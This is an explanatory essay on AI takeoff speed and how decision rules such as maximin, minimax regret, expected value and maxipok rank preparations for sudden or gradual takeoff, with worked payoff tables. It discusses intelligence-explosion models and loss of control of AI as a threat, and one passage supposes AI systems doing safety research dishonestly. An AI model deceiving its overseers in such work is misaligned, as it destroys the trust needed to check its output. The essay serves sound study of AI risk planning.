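# Worst-case planning and expected-value planning when the speed of AI takeoff is uncertain

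## Takeoff speed and the choices that depend on it

Takeoff speed is how long artificial intelligence (AI) takes to go from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. Some researchers expect this to take decades, others expect months, and a few think it could take days. A ten-year takeoff would give governments, AI companies and the people who fund safety research time to watch the new systems, argue about them and pass laws, but in a takeoff of a few weeks they would have to rely on whatever they had already prepared. Because nobody knows how fast takeoff will be, planners have to decide whether to prepare for the sudden case first or to divide their effort according to how likely each case is and how much they could achieve in it.

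Here, a takeoff is sudden if it lasts months or less, and gradual if it lasts years or decades. The researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord drew the same distinction in an early essay on the strategic side of the question. They measured takeoff from the first AI with near-human ability across a wide range of tasks to either an AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas or a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. Those two endpoints could be years apart.

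### Speed is separate from timing

Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level, and they are easy to confuse with takeoff speed. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) pointed out that someone can believe human-level AI is a very long way off and still expect very rapid progress after that. Conversely, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, notes that even aggressive forecasts of when human-level AI arrives may be consistent with a gradual takeoff.

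The arrival date of human-level AI and the speed of takeoff may still be correlated. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an online essay reconstructing the reasoning of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gives one reason. If human-level AI comes late, the world may by then have accumulated a large stock of computing power that new software could exploit all at once, which would make the takeoff faster. By this argument, early arrival favours a slower takeoff. This is a conjecture, but it shows why a forecast of early arrival does not imply a sudden takeoff.

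Bostrom divided takeoffs into three classes by their length, and he tied each class to what people could do while it lasted.

| Bostrom's class | Length | What people could do during it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try approaches one after another, train new experts, negotiate treaties, build new infrastructure |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply systems that already exist, with little time to analyse events or build anything new |
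| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Carry out simple actions that someone planned in advance |

The moderate class includes both sudden and gradual takeoffs, since a three-month takeoff is sudden and a five-year one is gradual. Most of the current argument is about this class. Few planners today are thinking mainly of a takeoff that lasts minutes to days, and the literature on that case can make sudden takeoff in general sound more exotic than it needs to.

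### How an intelligence explosion would work

The usual reason for expecting a sudden takeoff is the intelligence explosion, meaning rapidly accelerating progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. The statistician I. J. Good (1966) stated the core of the idea in *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine*. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines.

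In Bostrom's model, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the "optimization power" applied to it (skilled design effort) divided by its "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve). At first, human engineers supply the effort. At a point he called the crossover, the system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement, and from then on optimization power grows along with the system. Bostrom concluded that a takeoff, if it happened, would probably be explosive, though he conceded that a change that large and fast has no historical precedent.

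Readers disputed that conclusion early on. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, calls the argument one of the most controversial in the book, and its anonymised discussion thread contains a good objection. Before reaching human-level AI, developers would probably have used up the easy gains that Bostrom expected to come afterwards from buying more hardware or letting the system read the internet.

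A recent version of the argument, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), relies less on such windfalls. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They focus on software because a company can use a better program for research almost immediately, whereas new chips and factories take years. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

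Their model makes the condition for acceleration exact. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Software quality then improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After full automation the researchers are themselves software, so E rises in proportion to A. Substituting that in, the growth rate of A becomes a constant times A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, every improvement makes the next one come sooner. If λ is smaller, progress slows down even with a vast automated workforce, and existing estimates are too rough to settle the matter.

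The equation also leaves out several possible constraints on research. Experiments need computing power and data, some research tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more no matter how many researchers there are. Chan and colleagues consider whether each of these would slow progress and find the evidence mixed. An explosion could also compress three years of progress into six months and then run out of easy improvements, well short of the level at which a takeoff is complete.

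### Fast inside the laboratory, slow outside it

AI could improve very quickly inside a company while shops, hospitals and ministries carried on much as before. Bostrom's definition of takeoff concerns the ability of the most advanced system, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed one based on economic output. As Sarma and colleagues summarise it, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an unprecedented economic upheaval.

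There are good reasons to expect a gap. Companies use their newest systems internally before they sell them, and research is one of the first uses. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 expected companies or governments increasingly to keep systems with advanced research skills for internal use. Outside the laboratory, the pace depends on clinical trials, supply chains, regulators' approval and organisations' willingness to change how they work. Chan and colleagues allow that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if experiments and construction still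 took as long as before.

If AI advanced rapidly in the laboratory but spread slowly through the economy, the statistics that a finance ministry follows would hardly change, so planners would have little warning from them. Different preparations would also be needed at different times. Help for displaced workers has to be ready when AI spreads through the economy, while protection against the theft of a dangerous model has to be ready when the model first exists on a company's servers.

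### What speed changes

The most obvious difference between a fast and a gradual takeoff is how much warning engineers get. In a gradual takeoff, they see weaker versions of a problem before the dangerous one and can correct their methods in between. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that developers may need each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, which works better when the steps between generations are small. The essay concludes that a month during takeoff is more useful for safety research than a month before it, because researchers can by then experiment on the powerful systems themselves.

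Speed also affects how many people work on safety during the takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that safety research done today is short-sighted because nobody knows exactly what form advanced AI will take. Researchers in the middle of a gradual takeoff would know much more, and their work might be several times as valuable. There would also be far more of them, since public concern could grow to match concern about climate change, and the total amount of safety work might become hundreds of times what people had done before. These multipliers are guesses, and they leave out the possibility that AI systems could do some of the safety research, which has become harder to ignore since the two wrote. That would help most in a sudden takeoff, but people would then have the least time to check whether the systems were doing the research honestly.

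A faster takeoff can also widen one developer's lead over the rest. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If progress inside both companies becomes ten times faster and the rival still trails by three calendar months, the lead grows to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest advantage into a decisive one, for a state as well as for a company, and that the prospect alone might tempt rivals to act first. A gradual takeoff gives competitors time to catch up and customers time to license the technology. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a gradual takeoff more likely to preserve something close to the existing balance of power, though they would not say that a world of many competing AI developers is better overall.

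Finally, institutions need time to make decisions. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that governments usually find workable rules by deliberating and correcting mistakes, and that an intelligence explosion would demand decisions faster than this process can produce them. The strain would vary by field. In computer security, attack and defence might both speed up, but in biology defence might lag, because a virus copies itself while people have to manufacture, ship and inject vaccines.

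### Why planners cannot simply wait

The obvious response to this uncertainty is to wait until the speed becomes clear. Bostrom himself thought that in a slow takeoff, better solutions would appear along the way and make most earlier preparations obsolete, so early work could be wasted. Early action also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues considered the drawbacks of preparing for an early arrival of human-level AI, which is a question of timelines rather than takeoff speed. They list premature rules that burden small firms more than large ones, and spending that could have gone to present problems.

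Many preparations take longer than a sudden takeoff would last. Research programmes need years to mature, as the RAND study observes, and building a supply of trained people also takes years. Legislatures rarely move faster. Chan and colleagues make the same point about legal, institutional and physical safeguards, and they recommend that governments build them in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. A regulator might need three years to draft rules, hire inspectors and secure the sites they will inspect. If it starts on the first day of an eight-year takeoff, it has five years left to use these preparations. If the takeoff lasts six months, the preparations are finished two and a half years after it ends.

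Waiting for a clear signal would work only if the signal came early enough and people agreed on what it meant. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop in July 2025, and its report, *When AI Builds AI*, gives reason to doubt both. Some observers see AI-assisted research as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as one more software tool, like the spreadsheet that replaced paper. CSET concluded that, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works, new data may not settle the disagreement, and an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

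### The tools for comparing plans

Planners must therefore choose before they know how fast takeoff will be, as people insure a house before they know whether it will burn down. Suppose a house is worth $300,000, the chance that it burns down this year is one in a thousand, and insurance costs $400. The owner has two options, to insure or not, and faces two scenarios, fire or no fire. Each combination of an option and a scenario has a payoff, which is what the owner gains or loses.

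| Option | No fire | Fire |
|---|---|---|
| Insure | −$400 | −$400 |
| Do not insure | $0 | −$300,000 |

The expected value of an option is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In symbols, for an option a and scenarios s,

EV(a) = Σ p(s) × v(a, s)

where p(s) is the probability of the scenario and v(a, s) is the payoff. Insuring has an expected value of −$400. Going without has an expected value of 0.999 × $0 + 0.001 × (−$300,000), or −$300. Counted in dollars alone, the owner should not insure.

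Most owners buy insurance anyway, which isn't necessarily a mistake, because losing a home can be worse than losing the money it is worth. If an owner considers a fire as bad as losing $600,000, going without insurance has an expected value of −$600, and the policy is worth buying. Expected value can fully account for how terrible an outcome is, as long as the payoffs include it. The probability matters just as much. If the chance of a fire were one in 2,000 per year, the same owner's expected loss would be $300, and the policy would not be worth its $400 premium.

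For takeoff speed, the scenarios are sudden and gradual takeoff, or a finer division, and the options are different ways of allocating money and skilled people. If preparation is like insurance, the premium is the other work those people would have done. But an insurer pays after the fire, and nobody could compensate humanity for losing control of its most powerful technology. Preparation is closer to installing sprinklers, because it has to prevent or limit the harm beforehand.

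The comparison with insurance may also fail on the probabilities. An insurer has records of many thousands of houses, so it can justify the one-in-a-thousand figure. Economists call this risk, and they use the term Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, for cases where people can list the outcomes but cannot justify any probabilities for them. Takeoff looks more like Knightian uncertainty, since it has never happened and no forecaster has a record of predicting it. Some decision theorists reply that a planner can always state the odds at which she would bet, and that refusing to state them only hides her judgement. Planners who reject such odds can use rules that need no probabilities. Under maximin, they choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and under minimax regret, they choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available choice is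 smallest.

Some people would prepare for a sudden takeoff first because it would leave the least time to correct mistakes and might do permanent harm. They accept that some effort will be wasted if takeoff is gradual. Others would weight each case by its probability and by how much effort can achieve in it. They argue that a sudden takeoff should not get priority just because it is the most frightening scenario, since people and money are scarce and might prevent more harm elsewhere.

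## How three decision rules rank the same preparations

The planner's decision rule partly determines whether a better result in a sudden takeoff is worth a worse one in a gradual takeoff. In the table below, option A prepares for a sudden takeoff, option B prepares for a gradual one, and option C divides the effort between them. The payoffs run from 0 (worst) to 100 (best) and are illustrative, because nobody has measured real ones.

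| Option | Sudden takeoff | Gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| A: prepare for sudden | 30 | 50 |
| B: prepare for gradual | 5 | 80 |
| C: mixed | 22 | 74 |

All three plans do worse in a sudden takeoff, because people have less time to correct mistakes. C beats a coin toss between A and B, which would average 17.5 in a sudden takeoff and 65 in a gradual one. This assumes that a planner who splits the budget can pay for the most useful projects on each side and drop the rest.

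### Three rules, three choices

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the rule now called maximin. With v(a, s) again standing for the payoff, it selects the option a that maximises

min over s of v(a, s)

The lowest payoffs are 30 for A, 5 for B and 22 for C, so a planner who follows maximin chooses A. All three come from the sudden column, so the gradual column doesn't affect the choice. Raising B's payoff there from 80 to 100 would still leave the planner choosing A. According to Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Wald never argued for his rule and said only that it might appeal to some people.

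Savage himself thought the rule untenable and replaced payoffs with regrets. (He preferred the word "loss", because "regret" seemed to him too emotional.) The regret of an option in a scenario is

r(a, s) = [max over a′ of v(a′, s)] − v(a, s)

where a′ ranges over all the available options. The best available payoff is 30 in a sudden takeoff and 80 in a gradual one, which gives these regrets:

| Option | Regret if sudden | Regret if gradual | Largest regret |
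|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 8 |

C's largest regret is the smallest of the three, so a planner who follows minimax regret chooses C. The planner can answer critics by pointing out that no other plan on the list would have done more than 8 points better, whichever takeoff happens.

To use expected value, the planner needs a probability p that takeoff will be sudden. The expected values are then

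EV(A) = 30p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 20p

EV(B) = 5p + 80(1 − p) = 80 − 75p

EV(C) = 22p + 74(1 − p) = 74 − 52p

B and C are equally good when p is 6/23, or about 26 percent, and C and A are equally good when p is 75 percent. Below 26 percent the planner should choose B, between 26 and 75 percent C, and above 75 percent A. The estimate can therefore be quite rough. Someone who says 30 percent and someone who says 70 percent disagree a great deal about takeoff and should still adopt the same plan. (The calculation assumes that p is the same whichever plan the planner adopts, which is false if preparing for a sudden takeoff makes one more likely.)

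Maximin and minimax regret don't use probabilities, so each rule's choice stays the same however lopsided the odds are. If the chance of a sudden takeoff were one in a thousand, B would have an expected value of 79.9, C 73.9 and A 50.0. The maximin planner would still choose A and give up about 30 points of expected value, while the minimax-regret planner would still choose C and give up 6. Savage gave an example of the odd results this can produce. Someone in the 1950s is offered an even-money bet on whether internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. The possible regrets are the same on both sides, so under minimax regret he should toss a coin to pick one, although almost anybody would have been happy to bet that the engines would still be in use.

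### Evidence that maximin ignores

Savage also objected that maximin can make evidence worthless. For example, a man suspects his ladder is defective. If he replaces it, he loses 1 unit of value. If he uses it, he gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Under maximin, he replaces the ladder no matter how many tests suggest it is sound, because any policy of sometimes using it does worse than a loss of 1 in the scenario where it is defective.

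The same thing happens with takeoff. Suppose planners had a free warning indicator that was right nine times in ten, whichever takeoff was coming. If they adopted A when it pointed to a sudden takeoff and B when it pointed to a gradual one, they would score an average of 27.5 in a sudden takeoff and 77 in a gradual one. A maximin planner would ignore the indicator and adopt A, because 27.5 is less than the 30 that A guarantees. That choice gives up 27 points in a gradual takeoff to save 2.5 in a sudden one. Even following an infallible indicator would only tie with A, since the worst payoff would still be 30. A minimax-regret planner would follow the imperfect indicator, because the regrets from doing so are only 2.5 and 3.

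A strict maximin planner facing this table would have no reason to fund the search for early signs of an intelligence explosion, even though people in the field spend a lot of effort on it.

### An unwanted option reverses the choice

Minimax regret has a well-known defect of its own. Suppose we add option D, a crash programme that prepares only for a sudden takeoff and scores 60 if takeoff is sudden and 0 if it is gradual. Maximin and minimax-regret planners would not choose D, and an expected-value planner would choose it only if she put the probability of a sudden takeoff above about 66 percent. But adding D still changes the regrets of the other options.

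| Option | Regret if sudden | Regret if gradual | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| C | 38 | 6 | 38 |
| D | 0 | 80 | 80 |

The planner now chooses A instead of C, although the payoffs of A and C have not changed. D raises the best payoff in a sudden takeoff from 30 to 60, which adds 30 points to the regret of A, B and C in that scenario. The increase affects A's largest regret less than C's, because A's largest regret was in the gradual scenario.

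This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom that the ranking of two options should not depend on whether a third is available. Maximin and expected value both satisfy it. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised the objection against Savage's rule, and Savage illustrated it with a customer who tells the butcher that, since he has geese, she will take a duck instead of a chicken or a ham. In a planning committee that used the rule, a member who wanted A and was losing the argument could get A chosen by adding D to the agenda.

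Savage agreed that it would be absurd to say that the rule finds the best option, but replied that nobody had said so. He regarded it as a rule of thumb for cases in which probabilities are too vague to act on, and he thought it reasonable when the chosen option's largest regret is small compared with what serious alternatives risk in believable scenarios. The original table easily meets this condition, because the chosen option's largest regret is 8 points and the alternatives' are 25 and 30. Once D is added, the comparison is between 30 for A and 38 for C, which makes the case for the rule much weaker. By 1972 Savage had become harsher, and in the preface to the second edition he listed minimax rules among the ill-founded statistical devices of his day.

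His best defence of the rule may be his suggestion that it suits groups. Suppose Ann and Ben have to agree on a plan, but Ann puts the probability of a sudden takeoff at 10 percent and Ben puts it at 90 percent. Ann expects 48 points from A, 72.5 from B and 68.8 from C. Ben expects 32, 12.5 and 27.2. By their own estimates, C is 3.7 points worse than Ann's favourite plan, B, and 4.8 points worse than Ben's favourite, A. Ann expects A to be 24.5 points worse than her favourite, and Ben expects B to be 19.5 points worse than his, so C is an easy compromise.

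Now D becomes available. Ben expects 54 points from it, so by his estimate choosing C would lose 26.8 points, and A is now the plan that keeps the larger of their two losses smallest. The reversal looks much less foolish here, because Ben has something better to hold out for and the compromise moves towards him. As Savage remarked, a banquet committee that was about to agree on chicken might hear that goose was available and compromise on duck. He also saw that the group rule has drawbacks. It ignores how many people hold each opinion, so one Ben among a hundred Anns would have the same influence, and members can gain by misstating their probabilities.

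Other defenders have treated the reversals as a sign that the planner lacks firm probabilities, as she has already said. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, identified ambiguity, roughly this lack of probabilities, with violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Minimax regret also satisfies a weaker form of the axiom, which Puppe and Schlag (2006) state in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*. Under this weaker form, adding an option doesn't change the ranking of the existing ones if, in every scenario, some existing option does at least as well as the new one. An option that scored 25 and 40 would therefore make no difference. D does change the ranking, because it is the best plan for a sudden takeoff. One could argue that D is therefore relevant, since it shows how much a planner could have achieved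 in that scenario.

The switch to A also depends on requiring the planner to pick a single option. Savage's version of the rule lets her choose at random, with any odds. If she chose C with probability 5/7 and D with probability 2/7, her largest average regret would be about 27, less than A's 30, and she would no longer switch to A. Savage conceded that reversals still happen in other tables when random choice is allowed. A government also seems unlikely to choose its AI policy at random.

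### When every plan can end in extinction

Maximin satisfies the axiom that minimax regret breaks, but it cannot rank options that share the same lowest payoff. This happens if we add to the original table the outcome that worries planners most, a third scenario in which humanity dies out whatever anyone has prepared and every option has a payoff of 0. The lowest payoff of A, B and C is then 0, so maximin gives no guidance. Minimax regret still ranks the options as before, with C first, because every regret in the new scenario is 0. The expected values change but stay in the same order.

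Maximin violates the sure-thing principle here. This principle, one of the foundations of Savage's theory, implies that a scenario in which two options have the same result should not affect the choice between them. A and C have the same result in the new scenario, yet adding it removes the maximin planner's preference for A over C.

Bostrom (2013) noted in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that people can never eliminate the risk of extinction completely, because a physical catastrophe that began in a remote galaxy might destroy the Earth at any moment. Maximin then requires the action with the greatest benefit if extinction is imminent, which he said means "partying as if there were no tomorrow". He had made the same argument about a decade earlier in *Existential Risks*. If every extinction scores 0, all plans tie under maximin. But if the scores include the time before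 extinction, a planet-wide party might score 1 in the doomed scenario and the serious plans 0. Maximin would then choose the party, even if it scored only 2 in a sudden takeoff and 5 in a gradual one.

A planner can patch the rule by breaking ties on the next-worst outcomes, which brings back A but does nothing about the party. She can also reject any plan that is sometimes worse than another and never better, as Savage recommended, but this rules out none of A, B and C. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) describes a similar failure in a broader rule, the Hurwicz criterion, which uses only each option's best and worst payoffs and so can rank two plans equally even when one is never worse and sometimes better.

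The more natural repair is to consider only credible scenarios and leave out distant galaxies. The philosopher John Rawls also defended maximin only under special conditions, and the precautionary case for preparing for a sudden takeoff draws on those conditions. But the tie can return even among credible scenarios. People might lose control of AI in a sudden takeoff under any of the three plans, even if A made this less likely. If the planner lists "sudden takeoff and loss of control" as a separate scenario, all three plans score 0 there. A keeps its advantage only if she leaves sudden takeoff as a single scenario and treats the payoff of 30 as an average over the ways it might go. To work out that average she needs probabilities, and she probably turned to maximin because she did not trust them.

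### Maxipok

Bostrom's alternative, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. He reasoned that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, so lowering extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. That gain would normally outweigh anything else an altruist could do. He called maxipok a rule of thumb and accepted that there are other moral aims.

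Despite its focus on catastrophe, maxipok is a form of expected-value reasoning. If every OK outcome scores 100 and every catastrophe scores 0, the option with the highest expected value is also the one most likely to avoid catastrophe. On this scale, the 30 in the table means that A gives a 30 percent chance of an OK outcome in a sudden takeoff. A follower of maxipok would choose B if the probability of a sudden takeoff were below 26 percent, C if it were between 26 and 75 percent, and A if it were above 75 percent. So maxipok avoids the tie, but anyone who uses it has to estimate how likely a sudden takeoff is.

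The two-valued scoring has a cost, because it treats a mediocre future and a splendid one as equally good. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a counterexample. Advanced bioweapons create a 1 percent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce the value of the future by 5 percent. If P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, K is the value of the future when people do avoid it, x is the action and b is doing nothing, the change in expected value is

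(P_x − P_b) K_b + P_x (K_x − K_b)

If the undamaged future is worth 100, the world government changes expected value by (1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4. Under maxipok, the world government still ranks higher than doing without it, because only the first term counts, the gain from a higher chance of survival. The same problem could arise with a preparation for sudden takeoff that reduced the risk of extinction by giving one company or state lasting control of the technology.

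Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either excellent or close to worthless, since the second term would then hardly matter. Bostrom has defended a view of this kind, suggesting that many sufficiently good civilisations would improve until they came close to the best possible course. Forethought doubts this, because groups with different values might divide up the future's resources, which would produce every degree of success in between, and because a dictator might never come to care about what is good. The counterexample seems to refute maxipok as a strict principle, but it is a weaker objection to the rule of thumb, which can be right about most choices even if it is wrong about this one.

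### What axioms can settle

Decision theorists have tried to choose between such rules by asking which general principles each one satisfies. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) was an early study of this kind, and Puppe and Schlag extended its results. Maximin and minimax regret both rank all options consistently and prefer a plan that is better in every scenario, but they differ on two other principles. Maximin is the rule for planners who insist on the full independence of irrelevant alternatives. Minimax regret is the rule for planners who accept a weaker form of that principle and insist instead that a background risk they cannot influence should not change their ranking, even if the risk differs between scenarios.

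To see why the second principle matters, suppose that a foreign government's efforts add 40 points to every plan's payoff in a sudden takeoff. The lowest payoffs become 50 for A, 45 for B and 62 for C, so the maximin planner switches from A to C. The regrets stay the same because the outside help doesn't change what each plan contributes. The axioms make the disagreement over this switch precise but don't resolve it. Someone who cares about protecting people in the worst situation will find the switch sensible, while someone who cares about the difference her own effort makes will not.

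The axioms behind both rules also exclude the use of probabilities. One of them, symmetry, says that the labels of the scenarios must not matter. A planner who thinks a gradual takeoff more likely than a sudden one violates it. Another axiom says that splitting a scenario into several with the same payoffs must not change the ranking, which rules out giving every scenario equal weight. With two equally likely scenarios, C has the highest expected value, at 48. If someone divides gradual takeoff into three lengths and gives each of the four scenarios a quarter, B wins by 61.25 to 61. This is a fair objection to equal weights, but not to probabilities that a planner has reasons for. Savage, by contrast, held that anyone who ranks all options consistently and obeys the sure-thing principle is in effect using probabilities.

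Accepting symmetry may not commit a planner to maximin. Puppe and Schlag showed that Milnor's axioms single out maximin only if the ranges of possible payoffs in the different scenarios overlap. The ranges in the original table do not overlap, since the best payoff in a sudden takeoff is 30 and the worst in a gradual one is 50. If no other payoffs were possible, a rule that ignored sudden takeoff would also satisfy the axioms, and a planner who followed it would choose B.

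The payoffs don't follow from any axiom either, and modest changes to them can matter a lot. Suppose C scores 12 in a sudden takeoff instead of 22, because half-funded emergency measures are nearly useless. Maximin still ranks A first, and minimax regret still ranks C first. But for an expected-value planner, C is now best only when the probability of a sudden takeoff is between about 46 and 57 percent, whereas before it was best between 26 and 75 percent.

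## The precautionary case for preparing for a sudden takeoff

People who want to prepare first for a sudden takeoff can argue that maximin is right in special situations and that takeoff is one of them, without defending it for every decision. The idea that special situations can justify maximin comes from Rawls (1999), who in *A Theory of Justice* imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He argued that they would choose rules that protect whoever ends up worst off, because their situation has features that make maximin reasonable.

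### When maximin makes sense

Rawls called maximin "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". He thought it plausible when three conditions hold, which he took from the economist William Fellner:

- Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimate of them is extremely insecure.
- The person choosing cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
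- The other options have possible outcomes that she could hardly accept.

The three conditions support maximin best when they all hold to a high degree. Rawls used a choice between two options, whose payoffs depend on a number n, to show what happens when there is a lot to gain above the minimum.

| Option | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | n |
| Second | 1/n | 1 |

A follower of maximin always takes the second option, because its worst outcome, 1/n, is better than the first option's worst outcome, 0. That may be sensible caution if n is 2, but if n is a million, she gives up a chance at a million to guarantee a millionth. Rawls agreed that this is irrational, but replied that such extreme choices don't arise in the design of a just society. Anyone who applies maximin to AI needs to show that they don't arise there either, which is harder because advanced AI might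 bring enormous benefits.

Precautionary principles call for protective action before anyone has proved a serious harm likely. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner based one on Rawls's conditions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein retells Gardiner's main example in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). If you choose A, you will either receive $100 or be shot. If you choose B, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you don't know the probabilities, B looks like the obvious choice. Gardiner concluded that when Rawls's conditions hold, people should take precautions against the worst case. He thought climate change qualified, because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions.

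*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than his single core principle does.

A sudden takeoff fits two of the conditions fairly well. It has no precedent from which to estimate a probability, and it could lead to a permanent loss of control over AI, which people could hardly accept. Most of the dispute is about the condition that there is little to gain above the guaranteed minimum, because whether that holds depends on which preparation a planner has in mind.

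Gardiner also required the threat to be realistic. Hopster, who defends a precautionary principle for climate decisions, notes that all scholars working on the subject seem to agree. This requirement excludes the distant galaxies that made maximin absurd in Bostrom's example. A six-month takeoff seems to meet the requirement, because Chan and colleagues describe how one could happen and existing estimates are too rough to rule it out. A takeoff that lasts minutes is harder to defend as realistic.

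### How low the bar should be

Governments need some cut-off for deciding which threats to ignore. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. In some forecasts, severe risks from advanced AI are much more likely than that. The two-year limit may be the bigger problem, since a government that needs three years to build a regulator would have to start before the risk entered its assessment.

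In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argued that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. An emergency room accepts many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts likewise accept that some guilty people will go free because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price concluded that people who want to set aside the existential risks of AI have a much heavier burden of proof than people who want to take them seriously.

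Price's main historical case is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make the booster seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than one launch in 100,000, but engineers at the agency put the risk at about one in 100. Price proposed commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude standard for a technology that threatened the whole species.

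Price was writing about attention to AI risk in general, and his argument doesn't settle how much anyone should spend on preparing for a sudden takeoff. The same reasoning can be put in terms of expected value. Suppose a precaution costs c and cuts the probability p of a harm H by a fraction f. It is worth buying if

p × f × H > c, or p > c / (f × H)

Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion. A reporting scheme that costs $100 million and cuts the chance of the disaster by a thousandth is worthwhile if that chance is above 1 percent. A halt to AI development that costs $1 trillion and halves the chance is worthwhile only if it is above 20 percent. If the disaster were ten times worse, both thresholds would fall to a tenth, as Price's principle implies, but the threshold for the halt would still be 20 times the threshold for the reporting scheme. A risk can deserve attention and cheap precautions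 without justifying the most expensive response.

In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, a proposal for US federal agencies, Phillips-Robins (2022) argued against the precautionary principle. A probability that is tolerable for one kind of accident may be far too high for another, so officials need numbers to set the thresholds. Once they have those numbers, he argued, they might as well do a full cost-benefit analysis.

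### Four objections to maximin

Sunstein examined four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty, starting with the one he found weakest. Critics call the argument trivial, because a society that can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for a dollar should obviously do so. Sunstein replied that the disputed policies cost far more, so the question is whether to follow maximin when doing so is expensive, which means giving up the condition that there is little to gain.

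Economists have also objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Such a person would turn down a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth because of a 0.0001 percent chance of something terrible, even if the alternative was almost certain to be bad. Sunstein thought this objection failed because it relies on probabilities, while defenders of maximin are discussing cases that have none. He accepted that it has some force when uncertainty is bounded, as when people know only that a probability lies between 0.02 and 0.05 percent.

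The economist Milton Friedman followed Savage in denying that such uncertainty exists, since people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign. Sunstein replied that an observer could infer subjective probabilities from how his dogs react to cars and strangers, but the dogs would still face real uncertainty. He asked whether the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and saw no basis for an answer. Phillips-Robins sides with Friedman, arguing that even doing nothing is a bet about costs and benefits, so policymakers with bad estimates should improve them. He is right that policymakers can't avoid the bet, but a probability inferred from their choice isn't a good reason for making that choice.

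Sunstein thought the strongest objection was that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, since regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities. For takeoff, a range might be enough to choose a plan, because the mixed plan, C, had the highest expected value across a wide range of probabilities. If the only range planners could defend were 1 to 99 percent, they could not use expected value to choose a plan, and the precautionary argument would matter again. Sunstein thought such extreme cases do occur and that people are living with some of them now.

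He concluded that the choice depends on how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and on what people lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option could turn out at 10 or −5 and another at 15 or −6. A planner who follows maximin takes the first because its worst outcome is less bad. That is sensible if the drop from −5 to −6 means that people die, but not if the drop makes little difference and 15 is much better than 10. Planners can often make this rough comparison without probabilities.

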